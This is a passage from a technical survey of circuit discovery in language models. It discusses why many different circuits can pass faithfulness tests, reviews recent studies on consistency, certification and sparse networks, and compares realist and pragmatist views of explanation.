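The comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this. Most neurons have little effect on any given answer, so a group selected for its large effect will nearly always beat a random one. The control rules out the possibility that damaging any twelve neurons would do the same, but it doesn't test what the selected neurons contribute. Substituting values from other questions tests their contribution, at least among questions of the same kind. The neurons might still distinguish questions about capitals from other tasks, but ten questions in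 one format can't test that.

The two-step groups were much more specific to their own questions. Patching a group on its own question typically lowered the margin by 152% to 189%, but patching the same neurons on another two-step question lowered it by only 9% to 18%. No single group of twelve neurons works for all the two-step questions, even though they have the same form and a researcher might treat them as one task.

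### Several circuits for one input, or different circuits for different inputs

Two circuits for one task can arise in two ways. In a network with components a and b, each component might handle every input alone, as in the OR network, and then {a} and {b} are both faithful. Alternatively, a might handle half the inputs and b the rest, and then only {a, b} is faithful on the whole dataset. Here a search will return {a, b} every time it runs, even though that circuit combines two mechanisms.

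We can distinguish the two cases by splitting the dataset and searching each half separately. If the components divide the work, each half has its own circuit, but if each component can do everything, both circuits remain on each half. Chen and colleagues split the inputs this way when they searched GPT-2 small separately for the two name orders, and Bayat Makou and colleagues split them into word-frequency bands in Pythia. Other researchers have since asked more generally whether one circuit can work for every example of a task.

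### Consistency and specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani studied five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and science quizzes. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's parts by their estimated effect on the right answer and treated the top 10% as that example's circuit. A task's circuit contains every part that appears in at least half of its example circuits. They measured consistency as

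reuse = average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

To measure specificity, they set circuits to zero and compared the damage:

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts and once with single neurons. They estimated effects using attribution patching with averaged gradients and relevance patching, which changes how gradients pass backwards through the network.

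| Parts | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Averaged gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | Averaged gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The same heads and blocks recur in most examples of a task, but also in other tasks. Zeroing another task's circuit harms performance nearly as much as zeroing the task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Addition was partly an exception. When the components in addition's circuit but not in the comparison task's circuit were removed, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and an average of 25% on the other tasks.

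By contrast, the few single neurons that recur across a task's examples matter much more to that task than to others, except in IOI, where removing them left accuracy unchanged. But these neurons make up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

That low figure could arise even if the model solves every example the same way. The method ranks neurons by their support for the right answer, so a neuron that promotes "63" will probably rank highly only when the answer is 63. Estimates for single examples are also noisy, as Méloux and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Measuring some of the neurons' effects directly, and comparing only examples with the same answer, would show how much of the variation comes from the model solving examples differently.

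The choice of method also strongly affected which circuit was found. The two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23%, while the averaged-gradient circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Someone comparing published circuits could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between mechanisms.

### Several mechanisms in one dataset

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a faithful circuit can hide a mixture of mechanisms. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model two unrelated tasks. One was addition, and the other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. They searched for a circuit on each task alone and on an equal mixture, keeping 5% of the model's edges each time. A faithfulness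 of 1 matches the full model:

| Dataset used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit fails on the other task's examples, but the circuit found on the mixture does well on both. It shares 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both. A researcher who thought the mixture was a single task would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms based on the score.

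The same experiment also produced two different circuits for addition. The mixed circuit contains 43% of the edges in the addition circuit. Since both are the same size, the shared edges make up about 27% of all the edges in either one. Yet the two circuits are equally faithful on addition. So the model needs different edges for the two tasks, but addition alone doesn't determine which edges a search will return.

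Rai and colleagues then looked for different mechanisms within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, for example by adding a third person to IOI. They counted a circuit as transferring to another variant if it did about as well there as that variant's own circuit, allowing for random variation in the test prompts. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. For completing a repeated sequence, circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs.

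Transfer in one direction can simply mean that one variant needs more than another. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also handled two, but the circuit for two didn't handle three. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. Their circuits also had the lowest median edge overlap, 45%, compared with 54% for pairs that transferred both ways. Four of the seven were pairs of IOI variants.

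However, even a failure in both directions isn't conclusive if each variant has several faithful circuits. The search may have returned a circuit that works on only one variant, when another circuit, equally good on that variant, would have worked on both. The mixed circuit handled addition as well as the addition circuit did and also handled entity binding. A stronger test would be to search for a circuit on both variants together and then check which of its edges each variant needs.

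Researchers can't always know in advance how to divide a dataset, so Rai and colleagues tried to find the divisions automatically. Their program lists the edges with the largest estimated effects on each example, groups examples with similar lists and searches for a circuit in each group. In mixtures of tasks, every group contained examples from only one task. The method was less reliable within single tasks. Of the seven pairs that had failed to transfer either way, four showed a clear division between the examples each circuit worked on, and a fifth showed a weaker one. Random grouping produced a division in two of the seven. On the other pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

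### Families of prompts

Finding a separate circuit for every prompt also avoids averaging over examples. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) is a revision of the study that traced IOI circuits prompt by prompt. It used 3,000 prompts with 15 wordings and two name orders. At each attention head, the tracing program looks for a small set of incoming signals whose removal would stop the head from attending to the word it attended to. The researchers then grouped prompts whose circuits used similar edges and signals.

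GPT-2 small's circuits fell into groups by name order, and Pythia-160M's mainly by wording. Gemma-2 2B's circuits followed neither pattern clearly.

In GPT-2 small, the same name mover head works differently depending on whether the giver is named first or second. In a prompt that begins "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden", the giver is named first and the answer is "Kelly". Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and another head adds a matching signal at the end of the prompt, which makes the name mover head attend to "Kelly". When the giver is named second, the answer is the first name, and the name mover head uses more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

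GPT-2 small also seems to use different components for the same work. It uses a head in the fourth layer for one name order and a head in the fifth layer for the other, but the two heads receive nearly the same signal. Comparing only the components would therefore exaggerate the difference between the two circuits.

Some families may reflect minor differences in wording. Franco and colleagues compared two Pythia circuits, one for prompts about people "working at" a place and one for prompts about people "commuting to" it. Most of the heads and signals matched. One clear difference was that a head acted a second time in the "commuting to" prompt, perhaps because that prompt contains "to" twice.

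The program returns one circuit per prompt and doesn't look for others that would explain the same answer. The families are therefore evidence that the model treats different inputs differently, but they don't show that any input has only one circuit. Narrowing the task to a single question can make that even harder to show, because more circuits will pass a test with only one answer to match. *Query Circuits* searches for a circuit for a single question, which keeps the circuit from mixing mechanisms from different examples. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, 1.3% of a model's connections recovered about 60% of its performance on average.

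### Prompts the model gets wrong

A circuit can also match a model's correct answers without explaining its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested four kinds of IOI circuit, including the hand-made one, replacing everything outside each circuit with averages. The circuits gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it gets right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it gets wrong. Random guessing between the two names would match half of the errors. The circuits matched fewer because they usually gave the right name where the model did not.

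Confidence could explain such a gap, since models tend to make errors when the margin is small, and small margins are easy to overturn. The researchers compared right and wrong answers with similar margins. For one Llama circuit on science questions, this reversed the gap. The circuit matched 54.9% of the model's errors. It matched 80.0% of all the model's right answers, but only 46.7% of the right answers with margins similar to those of the errors. On IOI, a gap remained for every circuit they tested.

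The hand-made IOI circuit was missing attention heads that affect the model's errors. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a token position raised the share of those errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, a larger increase than matched random additions produced. The circuit's agreement with the model on correct prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The model made errors on only 225 of the 26,000 test prompts, so the improvement would have barely changed an average over all the prompts.

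## Stricter tests, and whether one answer is needed

The number of circuits that pass a test depends partly on what the test requires. In GPT-2 small, searches for circuits that only had to rank "Mary" above "John" returned circuits with little in common. The circuits had more in common when they had to match the model's probabilities for every word. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a framework for working out what a stricter test can and can't achieve.

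### Questions, admissible explanations and error

An interpretability task in this framework has three parts. One is a set of questions about the network, each with a weight. A question can concern an ordinary run ("What does the network output on this prompt?") or an intervention ("What would it output if we set this neuron to 1?"). Another is the class of explanations the researcher admits, such as all subsets of edges. The last is a measure of error, D, which compares an explanation's answers with the network's. The risk of an explanation e is its weighted average error:

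L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest risk, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. Earlier scores are special cases. For example, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L when every question is a swap of internal states and D is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

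Adding a question can remove explanations from the set that are exactly right on every question, but it cannot add any, because an explanation that is right on the longer list is also right on the shorter one. In the two-pathway network, adding interventions reduced the number of exact explanations from three to one.

This guarantee doesn't cover explanations with some error, and nearly every circuit in a language model has some. Suppose one circuit has an error of 0.1 on the first question and 0.3 on the second, while another has 0.2 on both. The first circuit is better if we ask only the first question, but the two have the same total error if we ask both.

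More data on the same questions gives a better estimate of each circuit's risk. This can break a false tie, such as one between circuits that differ only on prompts too rare to appear in a small sample, but it can't separate circuits whose risks are equal. In the two-pathway network, {A} and {B} are each right on both possible inputs, so someone who starts out equally confident in them will still be equally confident after a million runs.

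A researcher can also get a unique answer by allowing fewer explanations. If we allow only circuits without B, {A} is the only one with zero error. But we have learned nothing new about the network, so the uniqueness is an assumption. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts such restrictions if researchers declare them. It also recommends reporting the lowest risk among the allowed explanations, since a high value means that none of them fits. A low value is less informative, since {A} has zero error here even though we excluded circuits with B by assumption.

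Cross-layer transcoders show how a restriction can mislead. They replace a language model's MLP blocks with features that can each write directly to every later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a Boolean toy model with a known circuit. The transcoder matched the toy model's behaviour but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps.

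### More kinds of intervention

The framework deals with overdetermination mainly through interventions, which rule out any circuit that leaves out a part that affects the output. Changing one edge at a time may not be enough, since Chen and colleagues reported that removing one edge of their three-edge chain did almost nothing, while removing two ruined the behaviour. An experimenter could change each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges in turn, but there are about 528 million pairs to test.

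Interventions also become weak evidence for an explanation if the researcher allows unrestricted alignment maps, which can make almost any algorithm fit the network. Researchers therefore need to restrict which explanations they allow as well as make the tests stricter.

### Smaller circuits and sparse networks

Choosing the smallest circuit takes no extra work once the candidates are known, but it leaves ties between circuits of equal size. Some researchers have instead tried to train networks whose circuits are small to begin with. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) describes transformers trained so that most of their weights are zero. The circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely impaired performance on the task, which is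 evidence against a completely separate backup circuit. Several circuits could still share a few vital nodes and differ elsewhere. In a post, the OpenAI team concedes that such models are extremely expensive to train and deploy, so the method is unlikely ever to produce frontier models directly.

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated the main result and then tested the circuits more strictly. In one task, the model reads a sentence about two people and must end it with "him" or "her", matching the person named first. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which one person was male and the other female. On those prompts, a circuit can succeed by finding the gender of the first person, or by finding the gender of the second and choosing the opposite pronoun.

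Drori ran the search on a sparse network 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 of the resulting circuits met the accuracy threshold. Drori then tested them on prompts in which both people had the same gender, where the shortcut gives the wrong pronoun. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Some circuits predicted the opposite pronoun from others, and many gave the right one almost no probability.

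The search could even find circuits for behaviour that the model doesn't have. Drori searched for a circuit that answers "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which is nonsense in English. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. Some nodes changed their role after pruning. For example, one node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one.

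Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori adopted zero ablation early because it gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. A commenter on the post suggests a stricter test in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to disable, because someone who removes many nodes at once can choose removals whose effects happen to cancel. The adversary has to make one choice for a whole batch of prompts, since otherwise it could exploit noise and break good circuits too.

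None of these experiments compared the number of circuits in a sparse network with the number in an equally capable dense one. The closest evidence comes from the small Boolean networks described earlier, where a penalty that pushes weights towards zero was only weakly related to uniqueness. It is still unknown whether sparse networks have fewer circuits or just smaller ones.

### Explanatory virtues

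Philosophers have long argued about how scientists should choose between theories that fit the same data. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply that work to neural networks. They begin with a case in which two research teams analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms. To help choose between such explanations, they list virtues that they take to be signs of truth, including simplicity, accuracy on new data and the ability to explain several things at once.

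Simplicity alone has at least three measures: the number of entities, the length of the description in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. They can rank circuits differently. Suppose one circuit consists of ten scattered attention heads in GPT-2 small and another of all 24 heads in two layers. The first has fewer heads, but specifying ten heads out of 144 takes about 49 bits, while specifying two layers out of twelve takes about 6.

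Another virtue is being hard to vary, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define with the score

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score. Several explanations can meet this condition at once. In the two-pathway network, the explanation {A} meets it because removing A ruins its accuracy, adding B only makes it more complex, and exchanging A for B leaves the score unchanged. The same holds for {B}.

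Unification could break some ties that size can't, because it brings in evidence from other behaviours. If one of two equally good circuits contains induction heads that also explain other tasks, a researcher has a reason to prefer it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate current circuit research poorly on unification because most studies treat each circuit separately. But Li and Subramani found that the same heads and MLP blocks appear in circuits for unrelated tasks, so a preference for shared parts might just select components that every task needs.

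Ayonrinde and Jaburi think compact proofs are the most promising way to compare explanations. A researcher turns an explanation into a program that proves a lower limit on the model's accuracy. A better explanation should yield a higher limit, or the same limit with less computation. An explanation that only sounds right won't support a useful proof. No one yet knows how to get informative limits for much larger models, and two explanations that are mirror images of each other would still support equally good proofs.

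### Certification over continuous ranges

Ordinary faithfulness tests check only sampled inputs, so a circuit can match the network at every sampled point and differ from it at inputs in between. Hadad and colleagues address this with software that proves properties of neural networks. They join the full network to a copy of the circuit, give both the same input, and use the software to try to prove that their outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other throughout a region around the sampled inputs.

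They compared this with the same greedy search using sampled inputs, on four image tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images (TaxiNet). Each search returned one circuit for each of 100 batches of images. A circuit counts as robust if it stays within the tolerance over the whole region. Circuit size is the number of neurons for MNIST and the number of convolutional filters for the other tasks.

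| Task | Robust, sampled | Robust, certified | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The certified search scores 100% by design, because it removes a component only when it can prove that the circuit still matches. The main finding is the low scores for sampling. On MNIST, about four in five circuits that passed an ordinary test failed on some nearby input. The certified circuits avoided this with only about three more neurons, but the search took roughly 2,000 times as long, on networks that are tiny by current standards. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that the proof software can't yet handle state-of-the-art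 models.

They also certified circuits against every value that components outside the circuit could take for inputs in a region. On MNIST, 58.0% of the circuits found with zero ablation and 55.7% of those found with mean ablation met this standard. All the certified circuits met it, and they averaged 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation.

Hadad and colleagues did not measure uniqueness, but when the criterion is monotonic, their method could run the uniqueness check described earlier. For the 31-neuron MNIST network, the check would take 32 proofs, about as many as one greedy search.

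The answer would depend on how freely the components outside the circuit may vary. In the six-node XOR network, if these components all take their values from one other input, they always cancel, and all 16 faithful circuits pass. If each can take its value from a different input, only circuits that contain all five active nodes pass.

### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

Counting circuits overstates the disagreement if many of them compute the same thing. Checking this normally requires interpreting each circuit, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test that does not. It defines the interpretations of two models as equivalent if anything that implements one interpretation also implements the other.

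To apply the definition, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism alone. They then compare internal states, treating two sets of states as similar if a linear map turns one into the other. Each of n rounds makes two comparisons, one from each model's side, and asks whether the model is at least as close to its own variant as to the other model. If s is the number of times the answer is yes,

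congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

When the two models share a mechanism, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so s is roughly n and congruity is roughly 1. When every model is closer to its own variant, s is 2n and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first used transformers with known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They wrote four programs based on sorting and two based on counting, and generated 100 models from each. Models from the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between models from different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting models. The test therefore detects degrees of similarity as well as identity, at least when the algorithms differ this much.

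On indirect object identification, congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This was expected, since earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. But models in one family also share training data and design, which could make their internal states similar whatever algorithm they use. Comparing two models from the same family that use different algorithms would be a better test.

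The method compares whole models and requires a circuit for each before it can make variants. One could adapt it to rival circuits in a single model by making variants around each circuit and comparing the two sets. If Chen and colleagues' two nearly separate circuits had high congruity, that would suggest that both implement the same mechanism. Sun and Toneva did not try this, and a linear comparison could miss a non-linear match.

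### The realist view

Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm, and that if several explanations survive testing, the evidence is incomplete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a version of this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network that does well on new inputs has learned regularities from its training data and holds them in internal structures that researchers can uncover. They call the ideal explanation in terms of those structures the network's "ur-explanation" and argue that it is unique. An explanation is faithful in their sense if its intermediate states match the network's at every layer.

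That standard rejects many circuits that pass tests based on outputs. Drori's nodes with changed roles fail it, and so would a circuit that works only because its attention heads have lost their usual inputs. Realists can also point out that researchers can read every activation exactly, repeat any run and set any internal state, which no physicist or biologist can do. In most published cases where circuits tie, the tests used only a small part of the evidence this access could provide. If a network has two sufficient pathways, a realist doesn't have to choose between them, because the true account includes both.

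Chen and colleagues take the opposite position. Their Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis holds that a task has many distinct circuits, all faithful. But their circuits are faithful only in their outputs, so a realist can accept all their results and still deny that all the circuits describe what the model does.

A harder problem for realists is that even unlimited evidence singles out only the full network, as in the two-pathway example, so someone has to decide what a shorter explanation should leave out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept much of this. They say the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims, and they endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. There may still be one right answer at each scale, but researchers must agree on the scale and on how to measure precision before they can look for it.

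### The pragmatist view

Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict or control the network, so they consider it a waste of effort to choose between two circuits that do this equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leans this way. It argues that no single explanation of a network is correct for all purposes, but that which one is best becomes an objective matter once the researcher has fixed the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error.

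Circuits that score equally well on the test can still differ when used to predict or control the model. Someone who used one of Drori's 77 circuits to predict the model's pronouns could get the opposite of what the model does. Similarly, disabling {A] to stop the behaviour, on the assumption that it is the whole circuit, would leave B running.

A pragmatist can answer that these users asked the wrong questions. Predicting pronouns for two men requires prompts about two men, and stopping a behaviour requires a test of what happens when parts are disabled. If the task includes everything the user will need, any remaining exact candidates agree on all of it, so the choice between them doesn't matter. This is a good reply, but it is hard to follow in practice because users have to know in advance how they will rely on the explanation.

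Usefulness on a benchmark also doesn't rule out false discoveries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks. Twenty are enough for a p-value as low as 0.048. In one example, simple classifiers read the sentiment of film reviews from the internal states of BERT, a language model, and beat guessing at every layer. None of the layers did significantly better than 100 randomised versions of the model. Such a comparison is a cheap way to reject explanations that the method would find anywhere, but two rival circuits can both pass it.

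### Reporting the whole class

If the evidence supports several explanations, a researcher can report all of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this because naming only one suggests knowledge the researcher doesn't have. A complete list isn't feasible for a large network, since even counting the circuits is intractable in general. The researcher can report only a sample, and which circuits it includes depends on how the search was done.

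Reporting only what the circuits share is shorter, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the edges common to most of their circuits worked well. But it can lose the whole explanation. {A} and {B} have nothing in common, so the report would be empty. The accurate report is "A or B". For larger networks, a list of blocking sets can express such alternatives, where each set is a group of components, at least one of which has to remain.

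Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons that different circuits may be found: the search is unstable, several minimal circuits have the same function, or the model has several independent pathways. More runs or better estimates can reduce instability. If several minimal circuits have the same function, describing that function may be enough. If the model has independent pathways, a report that omits one is wrong about what happens when another fails. A list of circuits doesn't show which case applies, so researchers also need interventions.

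### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make the more modest request that researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For a circuit, these include the assumptions that it covers all the pathways the behaviour uses, that the intervention doesn't activate dormant ones, and that the score measures the right thing. They want a numbered section that lists each assumption with a test of it, an estimate of how the conclusion would change without it, or a finding that would count against it. They also want researchers to state in the abstract whether the claim is causal and which strategy supports it.

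Lin and Liu support the proposal with an audit in which one person read ten prominent papers. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two, three did so with caveats, and two kept the score and the claim separate. They chose the papers deliberately, so the figures don't estimate how common the practice is.

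In a larger audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers and again found no sections dedicated to assumptions. The audit counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for the missing assumptions, depending on how the coders' disagreements are settled. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract can't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so finding none is almost no evidence that the papers lack them. The coders also agreed only weakly about disclosure, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26.

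Lin and Liu are also hard on the best-known example in their audit. Wang and colleagues defined a completeness test to check whether their circuit for indirect object identification covers all causal pathways, and they reported that it failed the hardest version. Lin and Liu say that Wang and colleagues did not state that the circuit covers all causal pathways. Wang and colleagues didn't use the word "identification", but a reader could learn from their paper that the circuit was incomplete, which is the kind of information the proposed section is meant to provide.

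Lin and Liu expect the objection that such sections would become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for real tests of the assumptions. Disclosure takes much less work than certification or sparse training, but it does not rule out any circuits by itself. Its value depends on whether researchers then test the assumptions they disclose, for example by searching for a second circuit before publishing the first.
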